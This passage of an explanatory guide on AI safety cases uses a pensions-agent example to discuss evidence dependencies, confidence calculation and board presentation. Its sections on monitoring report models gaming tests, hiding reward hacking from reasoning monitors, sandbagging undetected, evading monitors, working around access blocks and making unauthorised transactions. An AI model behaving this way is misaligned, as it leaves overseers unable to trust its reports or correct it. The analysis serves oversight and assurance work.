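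Assuming independence is sometimes accurate enough. Barrett and colleagues, in their study of the robotics company, recommend looking for simplifications in a safety case and asking whether each is "true enough" for the decision. The difference between 1% and 3.5% might not change a decision about a month's trial with pensions below £1,000, since the losses would be small either way, but it could easily change a decision about all 200 clerks.

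### How one failure spreads

Several kinds of evidence can become weaker at once when a model notices it is being tested. The model may work more carefully in an evaluation, refuse a red team's requests more firmly and follow rules more closely in an alignment test. The board then sees three sets of good results, all of which may be due to the model recognizing the tests.

thezvi's commentary on Argon quotes a striking example from the model's reasoning. Argon decided against hijacking a compiler, a program that translates code, because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A test that records only actions would count this as good behaviour, but the stated reason wouldn't apply where the model expected no audience. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases where a model acts on its thoughts about graders or monitors in a way that undermines the meaning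 of a test result. It suggests treating tests with a lot of reasoning about grading much like tests whose questions leaked into the training data.

A monitor can also share errors with the agent it watches, especially if both come from the same model. If the agent reads a smudged 1 as a 7, a monitor built on that model may read it the same way and approve the draft. OpenAI used its own earlier models for some of the checks behind Astra's release, with GPT-5.4 looking for oversight gaming and GPT-5.6 Sol judging whether simulated work looked real.

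A related model can still be an effective monitor. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that OpenAI's GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger OpenAI model by reading its reasoning. But a monitor can do well on average and still fail on the same letters as the agent, and there is little published evidence on how often that happens. The pensions company can measure this with its 1,000 forged letters. It can also add a safeguard that doesn't read the letter, and so can't be affected by a smudge, such as a rule that stops a payment if the bank's name for the account holder doesn't match the pensioner's.

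Retraining can also weaken several kinds of evidence at once. If the supplier retrains the agent to resist the four successful forgeries, the new agent may also be worse at reading handwriting, or more likely to treat honest letters as suspicious. The accuracy tests, the probes and the red team's other findings all describe the old agent. The monitor's recall may have changed too, because the new agent makes different mistakes. If the supplier had instead added a filter outside the model, the findings about the model's internal workings would still apply, though the red team would have to attack the whole system again.

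A fix can also stop a test from providing new evidence. The investigators' letters are no longer a fresh test once the supplier has trained the agent on them. OpenAI partly avoided this problem with Astra by building some of its alignment tests after training had finished, including the one with the blocked command.

A safety case should therefore label every result with the version of the system tested, which can be difficult. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra, which OpenAI describes as representative of the released one. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and can differ from the scores it published at launch. A board comparing an old scorecard with a new one may be comparing different versions under the same name.

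### A penalty that made the evidence worse

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change over the training run |
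|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A manager who saw only the first row would have reported a big improvement. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, of which 112 were silent. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to the signs of shortcuts in its solutions, it took 1,260 at the end, of which about 459 were silent. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled while the model's open talk of hacking fell.

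In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. However, Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply to Argon or to other models.

Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* reports that OpenAI saw a model learn to hide its misconduct in this way in 2025. Google now avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

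That policy removes one cause of silent misbehaviour, but there may be others. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models with a different penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, the model learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A board should therefore ask whether the developer deliberately punished admissions of misconduct, and also which other training pressures could have affected the written reasoning.

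The remedy is to compare what a model reveals with a separate measure of what it does. Suppose the pensions agent adds a note whenever it is unsure about a letter, and an update cuts these notes by 61%. The agent may have become better at reading, or it may have stopped flagging doubt. Telephone checks on drafts without notes would help the company tell which. If the error rate in those drafts has risen, the company has lost a useful warning, even if the agent's work looks tidier.

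### Better behaviour and weaker monitoring in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports good and bad results that an executive has to read together. Astra respected boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed its employees' tasks. But Astra was also harder to monitor. When instructed to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

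The loss of monitorability weakens the good result from the replays. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the replays from the model's written reasoning, and a model that reveals less in that reasoning will receive fewer flags.

The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. If the two models had misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's (34/73, or 47%), for example 42% of Astra's and 90% of Sol's. That would be a steep drop, so the result still favours Astra. But a smaller drop would explain part of the improvement, so the board should ask how much the share it caught actually fell.

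OpenAI also compared the models on only the tasks where neither wrote about being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This helps, but it depends on the same weakened source, because a task stayed in the comparison if Astra recognised the test without writing about it.

Other tests counted what the models did, so they depend less on the models' reasoning. When a warning or access restriction blocked them, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated office work without special instructions about asking for approval, Sol caused harmful outcomes such as unauthorised transactions in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. These results also support the claim that Astra behaves better. Test recognition could still have affected them, but Astra would have to be hiding a lot of bad behaviour to cancel differences this large.

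In response to the worry about monitoring, OpenAI says the findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which it told the model to evade the monitors. In its other tests, Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

The reply is partly right, since being able to evade monitors doesn't mean Astra tends to do so. But it is also somewhat circular, because OpenAI uses the alignment results to argue that weaker monitoring is tolerable, while some of those results depend on the monitoring. Astra also showed signs of trouble without being instructed to evade monitors, since merely telling it about a monitor could make it write less. The reply is less convincing now than it was in September, because OpenAI's November study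 found Astra quietly underperforming on safety research without instructions to do so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

How much this matters depends on the deployment. OpenAI thinks a record of actions would be enough to reveal many highly destructive acts, but that deliberate underperformance is often hard to tell from an unintended failure. A wrong account number is visible in the pensions agent's draft, whatever the agent writes in its reasoning. A company that wants Astra to run its safety tests would depend much more on the evidence that has weakened.

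### Removing one item at a time

A board can look for these dependencies without technical training. For each piece of evidence, it can ask the people who wrote the case which claims they would have to withdraw or weaken without it.

| Item removed | What else falls | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's test of 300 letters | Very little | The company's much larger run on last year's letters |
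| The run on last year's letters | The expected error rate, and with it the monthly triggers | The finding that some forgeries succeed |
| The fraud investigators' exercise | The claim about forgery and the monitor's tested recall | Accuracy on honest letters |
| Interpretability findings | Nothing, because the company has none | The whole case, with the same doubt about test recognition |
| Monitoring | The limit on losses and the check on the share of handwritten letters | Results from before launch, for as long as conditions stay the same |

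The company might be tempted to spend less on supplier tests after reading the first row. It should respond to the second by examining the old letters more carefully, because the triggers depend on them.

But removing items of evidence one at a time can miss a shared assumption. If two items depend on the same assumption, each still seems to support the case when the other is removed, even though both would fail if the assumption were false. The board should therefore repeat the exercise with assumptions, by listing those behind each item, finding the most common ones, and asking what evidence would remain if each were false.

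Barrett and colleagues found that attacking the systems used to assure safety can lead to harm. If the pensions agent could edit its own logs, the monitoring figures, the monthly error counts and any tests built from past failures would all become doubtful at once.

In the pensions case, the assumption that most needs attention is the more ordinary one that the contact details on file belong to the pensioner. The monitor compares each draft with the pensioner's records. The clerk phones the number in those records, and so do the staff who check random drafts to estimate how many wrong ones the monitor missed. A criminal who persuaded the company to change the phone number, then sent a forged letter about the bank account, could get past all three checks. The monthly error count would also stay low, because the criminal would answer the phone and confirm the change.

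None of the five branches contains evidence for this assumption. The company should make it a separate sub-claim and ask the fraud investigators to try changing a pensioner's telephone number before they send a forged letter. Until it has the result, the company could refuse to change a pensioner's bank account within 90 days of a change of telephone number, unless the pensioner confirms the new account by replying to a letter sent to an address that was on file before either change.

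## Combining many doubts into one level of confidence

The pensions board now has a long list of doubts, including tired clerks, forged letters and telephone numbers that a criminal may have changed. A board member will eventually ask how confident the company is in the whole case.

### Risk and confidence are different numbers

The company claims that the chance of losing more than £1 million in a year is below 1 in 1,000. Confidence in that claim is a separate figure. Barrett, Fox and colleagues illustrate confidence with a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20. If that record is a good guide to the future, people can be 95% confident in the next prediction of sun.

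A board needs both numbers because the argument may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine them like this, where c is confidence in the argument, r₁ is the risk if the argument is right and r₂ is the risk if it is wrong:

overall risk = c × r₁ + (1 − c) × r₂

Suppose the board is 90% confident in the case, and the chance of losing £1 million would be 1 in 50 if the argument were wrong:

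0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029

That is about three times the claimed risk, and most of it comes from the 10% doubt. If the company tightened its claim to one in ten million without improving the argument, the overall risk would still be about 2 in 1,000.

The formula also shows why the month's trial with twenty clerks needs less confidence. Even if all of its 830 or so drafts were wrong and each led to one misdirected payment, the £1,000 limit on monthly pensions would keep the loss below £830,000.

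### Adding doubts and multiplying confidences

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried two simple rules on a made-up fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The developer claims that it would take no more than seven days to detect a new type of attack and take its model offline. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Each step rests on a piece of evidence and an assumption, for example that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. These make six components, and the seventh is the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay.

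The first rule adds up the doubts, where doubt is 100% minus confidence. The total confidence is then at least

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇)

The second rule multiplies the confidences:

c₁ × c₂ × … × c₇

The example uses invented confidences of between 60% and 90% for the components. The doubts add up to 150%, so the first rule gives a lower bound of zero on overall confidence. The second rule gives 17%.

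They then asked how sure the developer would have to be of each component to be 95% sure of the whole. Under the first rule, the seven doubts can total at most 5%, or about 0.7% each. Under the second, the confidence in each component has to be the seventh root of 0.95. Both rules require about 99.3% confidence in each component. Few people could honestly be 99.3% sure that executives would switch off a profitable model within a day.

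Real cases are much larger than this fragment. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published cases with an average of 370 claims, pieces of evidence and defeaters. With only 100 components at 99.3% confidence each, multiplying the confidence levels gives about 50%, and adding the doubts gives a lower bound of 30%.

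### Finding the doubt that matters most

The rules are more useful for comparing doubts. The fragment has two defeaters: attackers have sometimes gone undetected for weeks, and executives under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recalculated the total as if the developer had refuted each in turn.

| Defeater refuted | Component that improves | Confidence in the whole fragment |
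|---|---|---|
| Neither | | 0.17 |
| Attacks can go undetected for weeks | Evidence on detection, from 0.6 to 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Executives may ignore the procedure | Evidence on shutdown, from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.20 |

One proposed method is for the developer to deal first with any doubt, or "defeater", that challenges the logic of the argument or would force a major redesign. The developer then scores each remaining defeater by adding the probability that it is real to the effect of refuting it, and dividing the sum by the effort needed to settle the question. The defeater about detection scores 1.38 and the one about executives scores 0.85, so the developer should investigate detection first.

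The order is sensible, but the effects hardly influence the score because they are only 0.08 and 0.03, while the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65. A defeater that is almost certainly real but barely matters could therefore rank first. The researchers recommend testing how different weights change the order. Multiplying probability by effect would avoid much of the problem.

### Why the total can mislead

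Multiplying assumes the doubts are independent. In the fragment, the same team and budget might support both detection and shutdown, so cuts could weaken both. If two claims must both hold and each has 90% confidence, multiplying gives 81%, but the true figure is 90% if they only ever fail together. When claims share causes of failure, multiplying therefore gives too little confidence that both hold, but too much confidence in a pair of backup safeguards, where only one needs to work. Adding the doubts doesn't assume independence, which is why it gives a more cautious answer.

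Both rules also give every component equal weight. A one-point doubt about detection counts the same as a one-point doubt about anything else, even though early detection might give the developer time to find another way to limit the damage.

Oddly, a more thorough case scores lower. Suppose the pensions company was 86% confident in its case before anyone thought about changed telephone numbers. It adds the missing sub-claim and, after some work, is 95% sure of it. Multiplying the two figures gives 82%. The case is better because it covers a danger it used to ignore, but a manager judged on the total would have got a higher score by leaving that danger out.

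Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both rules but no longer recommend either for general use. They now choose a rule based on how the sub-claims relate. Their example has three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the sub-claims relate | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how the doubts overlap | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and the doubts are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
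| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, taking each confidence as if the earlier sub-claims held | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the danger | Take the average | 85% |
| All address the same concerns | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the parent claim in an independent way | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

An author can get a high number by choosing a convenient row, so the board should ask why the author chose that row. For the cyberattack fragment, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying is exactly right, because each step builds on the one before. The total is low because of the invented confidences, not because the rule is faulty.

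### Bayesian networks and methods that record ignorance

When sub-claims affect one another in complicated ways, specialists can use a Bayesian network, a diagram of what depends on what, with probabilities attached. Bloomfield and Rushby use one to assess how much a passed software test proves. The test result depends on the software and on the answer key that testers mark it against, and both depend on the specification. With the probabilities they invented, faulty software would pass 33% of the time. Requiring a specification that is easy to test makes a good answer key more likely and cuts this to 13%. The pensions company has the same dependency, because it marks the agent's drafts against its own record of the correct accounts.

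Someone building a network has to supply a probability for each item under every combination of its causes, so an item with four yes-or-no causes needs 16 probabilities. Simpler versions need only one weight per cause and a couple of settings. Diemert and Weber estimate that a simplified network for a case of about 350 parts would require 480 decisions and take 14 hours. They assume that software can fill in most of the settings for four-fifths of the steps, and that judging a piece of evidence takes five minutes on average. That may be enough time to record a view already formed, but it is hardly enough to assess a red-team exercise from scratch.

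Other methods separate doubt caused by bad news from doubt caused by a lack of news. One is Dempster–Shafer theory, which would take 26 hours on the same estimate. Another is subjective logic, which Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, apply to safety arguments. If r observations support a claim and s count against it, then usually

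belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Eight observations in favour of a claim and none against it give 80% belief, no disbelief and 20% uncertainty. For another claim, 80 observations in favour and 20 against give 78% belief, 20% disbelief and 2% uncertainty. The belief is nearly the same, but the first claim needs more evidence and the second has a known problem. A board shown only a single percentage would not see this difference.

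Quantifying AI risk in this way is still at an early stage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours Bayesian networks because they produce ranges and don't require a history of catastrophes. This is an advantage, but without a history there is nothing to check the estimates against. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a progression of methods, from naming the worst case to plotting a family of risk curves that also show confidence in the estimates. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that quantitative methods could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

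### Using language models as a panel of estimators

All these methods need starting probabilities, and many claims about AI have no data to supply them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped when its estimates were close together, or after five rounds. In calculating the final figure, the researchers gave more weight to members whose answers had stayed consistent.

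The researchers tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans had more recent information. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration doesn't show that a panel can tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if 30 of 100 events happen, someone who answers "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated.

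The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case was real. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, at 19%. Repeated runs differed by only a few points. But 50 copies of one model probably share the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different knowledge. The seven higher estimates are also too close together to help a developer much in deciding which defeater to tackle first. A newer model should forecast better, but success at forecasting news events would still be only indirect evidence that it can judge defeaters in a safety case. The researchers suggest combining models with human experts.

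### Whether to report a number at all

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who write safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods of measuring confidence, and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced judgement to a number.

Words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. They contrast this with the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on risk figures that were far too optimistic while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Numbers make disagreements easier to see, but they can also lead people to overlook a warning that nobody has quantified.

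Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA provided the strongest evidence against the methods. They examined 12 of them and found that they could produce implausible results. In one example, when the researchers lowered confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people should check the logic before calculating anything. The standard they set in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) is that no credible doubt remains. Reviewers would therefore reject a case with a hopeless hazard list before anyone worked out a percentage. Bloomfield and Rushby use numbers mainly to compare arguments, find weak points and decide how much effort a less critical system deserves, and they warn against relying on the absolute figure. Barrett, Fox and colleagues reached the same view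 after trying the method.

The reply resolves only the absurd cases. In ordinary cases, three reasonably well-supported sub-claims can still give an overall confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how people think the sub-claims relate. The standard of logic is also hard to meet for AI, because Bloomfield and Rushby wrote it for conventional systems that their developers understand almost completely. A board should therefore be suspicious of "we are 95% confident", but a calculation that identifies the weakest part of the case is still useful.

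### What to give an executive

An executive can use a range for the overall confidence, the two or three doubts that affect it most, and the cost of reducing each one. Suppose the pensions case depends on four claims all being true, and reviewers have found no gap in its logic. The company is 97% sure that last year's letters resemble this year's, 90% sure that its checks stop enough forgeries, 85% sure that criminals can't change a telephone number first, and 95% sure that staff will act on alerts in time.

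The doubts add up to 33%, so confidence in the whole case is at least 67%. It can't exceed 85%, the confidence in the weakest claim. The range is therefore 67% to 85%, and the company can work out what further work would do to it. (All the figures are invented.)

| Doubt | Work that could reduce it | Cost | Range if the work goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals may change telephone numbers | Fraud investigators try to do it, raising confidence to 97% | £15,000 and three weeks | 79% to 90% |
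| Forgeries may get past the checks | A new check on the receiving account, raising confidence to 96% | £40,000 and two months | 73% to 85% |
| Staff may miss alerts | Weekend cover, raising confidence to 98% | £60,000 a year | 70% to 85% |

The range depends on the four starting figures, so the company should also show how it changes if they are too optimistic. If every doubt is twice as large, the range falls to between 34% and 70%. That would matter a lot to a board deciding on all 200 clerks, but telephone numbers would still be the biggest doubt.

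The investigators' exercise is the cheapest item and would raise the lower end of the range the most, so the board has good reason to wait three weeks for it. If the investigators manage to change a number, that will confirm the doubt, and the company will have to fix the process before it can claim more confidence.

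## Presenting the case to people without technical training

The full safety case for the pensions agent could easily run to 300 pages, and the board may have half an hour for it. A layered document lets the directors read one page and still trace any sentence on it to the evidence. They couldn't check a summary sent on its own, and if management sent all 300 pages, they would depend on whoever talked them through it.

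A short argument of perhaps ten pages follows the first page, with the main doubt about each claim next to that claim. The full technical case comes after it, with the test reports, red-team records and calculations. Every sentence on the first page cites a paragraph in the short argument, and every paragraph there cites a dated item in the technical case. A director can ask the author to find the evidence for any sentence, and if that takes a week, the sentence was probably an opinion.

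The first page also has to include any doubt in the technical case that could change the decision. This is harder to check, because readers can't tell from the page what its author left out. A reviewer can check by reading the technical case first, writing down the most worrying doubts, and then looking for them on the first page.

### What the first page has to hold

| Element | Pensions example | Paragraph |
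|---|---|---|
| Decision and options | Approve a month's trial with twenty clerks, on pensions below £1,000 a month. The alternatives are full use by 200 clerks, a three-week delay, or no agent. | 1 |
| Claim | Even if all 830 or so drafts are wrong and each misdirects one payment, the trial will lose less than £830,000. | 2 |
| Main reasons | The agent cannot release payments: IT staff tried from its account on 3 March and failed. It made 36 mistakes on last year's 100,000 letters; clerks make about 40. | 3–4 |
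| Strongest reasons against | Of 400 forged letters, one got past both the agent and the clerk. A criminal who first changed a pensioner's telephone number might get past every check. | 5–6 |
| What is unknown | Whether a criminal can change a telephone number. Whether clerks will keep reading the drafts. | 6–7 |
| Conditions | A clerk approves every draft. The model version stays the same. First payments to new accounts wait seven days. | 8 |
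| What would reverse the decision | The agent releases a payment, or clerks find three wrong drafts in the month, when the expected number is 0.3. | 9 |

Someone who opposes the approval should usually write the fourth row, or at least agree that the author's version is fair. If the page is too long, the author should cut reasons in favour before reasons against, since the board already knows from the recommendation which way the author leans.

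The last row holds the triggers, and it is easy to leave out because it concerns a future that everyone hopes to avoid.

### How a slide buried a doubt about Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers used slides to brief managers on whether the foam could have broken through the wing's heat-resistant tiles. In the title of one slide, the engineers wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", which meant that the predictions probably overstated the damage. At the bottom, in small type, they gave the estimated volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, which was 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

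The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised this slide in its 2003 report, drawing on an analysis by Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of information. The board thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were in danger. It also objected to NASA's habit of using slides instead of technical papers.

Managers also turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing, so the slide was not the only failure. But the engineers had found and written down the most important doubt, and the slide's layout made it look like a detail. The figure of 640 would have been hard to miss on a page with a row for the strongest reasons against.

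### What people understand by "unlikely"

People who write about risk often use words such as "unlikely" because they seem easier than numbers, but readers disagree about what these words mean. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to phrases such as "highly unlikely". The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely about other phrases.

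Budescu, Por and colleagues tested more than 10,000 members of the public in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Participants read sentences from a report by the UN's climate panel, which defines "unlikely" as a chance below 33%, "very unlikely" as below 10% and "very likely" as above 90%. Some participants could look up these definitions in a table, while others saw the range printed beside the phrase.

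People tended to read the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. They often took "very likely", for example, to mean around 70%. Printing the percentage range beside each phrase brought their answers closer to the official meanings, which is a good reason not to put definitions in an appendix.

Even a reader who knows the panel's definitions learns little from "unlikely", which covers both 1 in 1,000 and 3 in 10. The pensions board would probably accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £1 million but refuse a 3 in 10 chance. The author should write "unlikely (less than 1 in 1,000 a year)", or give only the number.

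### Framing and stated uncertainty

The same number can also lead to different decisions depending on how the author words it. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982), patients, doctors and business students chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of every 100 surgery patients survive the operation and its immediate aftermath, and others read that 10 of every 100 die. Only 18% of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients.

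"The agent is 99.96% accurate" and "the agent would make mistakes with 36 pensioners' payments a year" could have a similar effect on a board. The first page should give both successes and failures out of the same total. It should also use the same wording for the agent and the clerks, because giving the agent's accuracy but the clerks' mistakes would slant the comparison.

Some managers leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look unreliable. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). The experiments, one of which ran on the BBC News website, used facts on subjects such as migration and global warming. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and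 mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers.

So the author loses little by writing "36 mistakes, with a likely range of 25 to 50" instead of "36 mistakes". The range matters because it includes the clerks' 40 mistakes, which means the agent may be no better than the clerks. If the author gives only the two single figures, the board may conclude that the agent is better.

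None of these experiments studied executives. The NATO officers and the doctors come closest because they make serious decisions at work, but they answered alone and their answers had no consequences. The findings are a good basis for choosing words and numbers, but a much weaker one for predicting how a board will vote. The trust experiments also didn't measure the quality of decisions, and they concerned present facts rather than future harm.

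### Why coloured ratings mislead

Many boards are used to red, amber and green ratings, which often come from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Suppose the pensions company rates a yearly likelihood below 10% as low and one from 10% to 50% as medium, and rates a loss between £100,000 and £1 million as medium. On its matrix, a medium loss is green if its likelihood is low and amber if its likelihood is medium.

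| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Average yearly loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals change telephone numbers, then bank details | 9% | £900,000 | £81,000 | Green |
| A faulty scanner garbles a batch of letters | 11% | £110,000 | £12,100 | Amber |

The board would deal with the scanner first, although the fraud costs almost seven times as much on average. The calculations are correct, but the matrix puts 9% and 11% in different bands and £110,000 and £900,000 in the same band.

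Louis Anthony Cox analyzed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When the more severe risks are less likely, a matrix can be worse than choosing at random. This is a serious objection to using matrices in AI safety cases, where the worst outcomes are usually among the rarest.

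A matrix also doesn't show what a remedy would cost or whether two risks share a cause. When people use colours for evidence, the same colour can mean different things. One manager might mark a test amber because the agent narrowly passed, and another because nobody has run it yet. These need different responses, so untested items should have their own colour, such as grey.

People defend risk matrices because they are quick and start discussion, which is a reasonable case for using them to sort a long list of minor risks. For the few risks that could decide the vote, the author has to estimate the chance and the loss to pick a square, and might as well show the board those estimates.

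### Showing evidence and confidence separately

A single confidence figure can hide as much as a colour. Barrett, Fox and colleagues, who advise communicating confidence visually rather than in text as far as possible, propose a display that keeps four judgements apart: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how far experts agree, and the confidence that results. Here is how the four claims behind the pensions company's confidence range might look, with words that a designer could turn into bars or dials:

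| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Expert agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's letters resemble this year's | Strong: a full year of letters | Strong | High | 97% |
| The checks stop enough forgeries | Moderate: 400 forged letters in ten days | Moderate: clerk and monitor read the same letter | Divided | 90% |
| Criminals can't change a telephone number first | None: nobody has tried | Moderate | High | 85% |
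| Staff will act on alerts in time | Weak: no weekend drill | Moderate | Divided | 95% |

The 90% confidence in the second claim is based on a test, while the 85% in the third is a guess. A director who saw only the last column would think the two claims were in much the same state. The high agreement among experts on the third claim is little comfort, because none of them has tested it. The fourth claim should worry the board too, since 95% is a lot of confidence to have when the evidence is weak and the experts are divided.

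Barrett, Fox and colleagues did not test the display on executives, so nobody knows whether showing people four things instead of one leads to better decisions or just more misreading. The pensions company could learn something by giving half its directors the single figure and the other half the full display, then asking each group where it would spend the next £15,000.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

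Anthropic's Risk Reports from February and August 2026 are useful examples of how a developer explains a long argument to outsiders. However, each covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use, so neither is a request to approve one deployment.

The February report has over 100 pages, with a summary of about five pages near the front. In the summary, Anthropic compares four threats in a table: sabotage by its models, automated research, known types of chemical and biological weapons, and new types of these weapons. For each threat, the table gives a description, the relevant models, their abilities, the protections, future plans and an overall rating. The later sections follow nearly the same order, so a reader who sees "real-time classifier guards" (filters that block dangerous answers) among the protections can quickly find the numbered section about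 them.

The ratings are much less clear. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible", and from new weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary gives no numbers for these ratings, although Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports on its policy page as documents that "quantify risk". The last rating also combines the size of the risk with how much Anthropic knows about it, while the four-part display would show the two separately.

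Anthropic assesses both its marginal risk and the absolute risk if every developer behaved as it does, but the summary table gives only one rating per threat, without specifying which risk it refers to. The scale is also too coarse to show change. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the company's earlier models as "very low, but not fully negligible". A reader comparing that description with the newer rating can't tell whether the risk rose, fell or stayed the same.

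The February table has no row for reasons against the ratings. One important doubt appears in brackets in the row about future plans, where Anthropic says it hopes to develop new ways of assessing automated research, "especially as current methods saturate". METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and concluded that it did not adequately support the "very low" rating.

By August, Anthropic was more direct. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company as saying "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in ability. An executive can act on that statement, for example by asking what has replaced the tests.

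The August report is longer, at 186 pages, but its main argument is easier to follow. Anthropic divided the section on misalignment (models acting on aims or reasoning that people would object to) into eight numbered claims, most with full-sentence headings such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A reader can get the outline of the argument from the table of contents alone.

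The headings also contain a whole scale of unnumbered words, including "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". These matter more than usual because Anthropic breaks each risk into factors that multiply: the chance that a type of misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. According to the headings, severe misalignment that is widespread but undetected is "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose one director reads these as 1% and 70%, and another as 10% and 55%. Leaving aside the size of the harm, they get:

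0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%

0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5%

Both readings are reasonable, and one result is fifteen times the other.

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low", it thought its claims still supported "very low" but was less certain of them, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The change was prudent, but a director who sees only the new word will think Anthropic calculated a higher risk. It would have been clearer to write "Very low on our argument, but we trust the argument less than in February".

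Anthropic named four limitations of this argument, beginning on page 67. One is that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and it acknowledged that many of its other claims would also fail if they are. A safety case for a board should state that dependence on the first page. thezvi complains more generally that Anthropic several times conceded an objection and then left its conclusion unchanged. The higher rating partly answers this complaint, since Anthropic did change the rating because of uncertainty.

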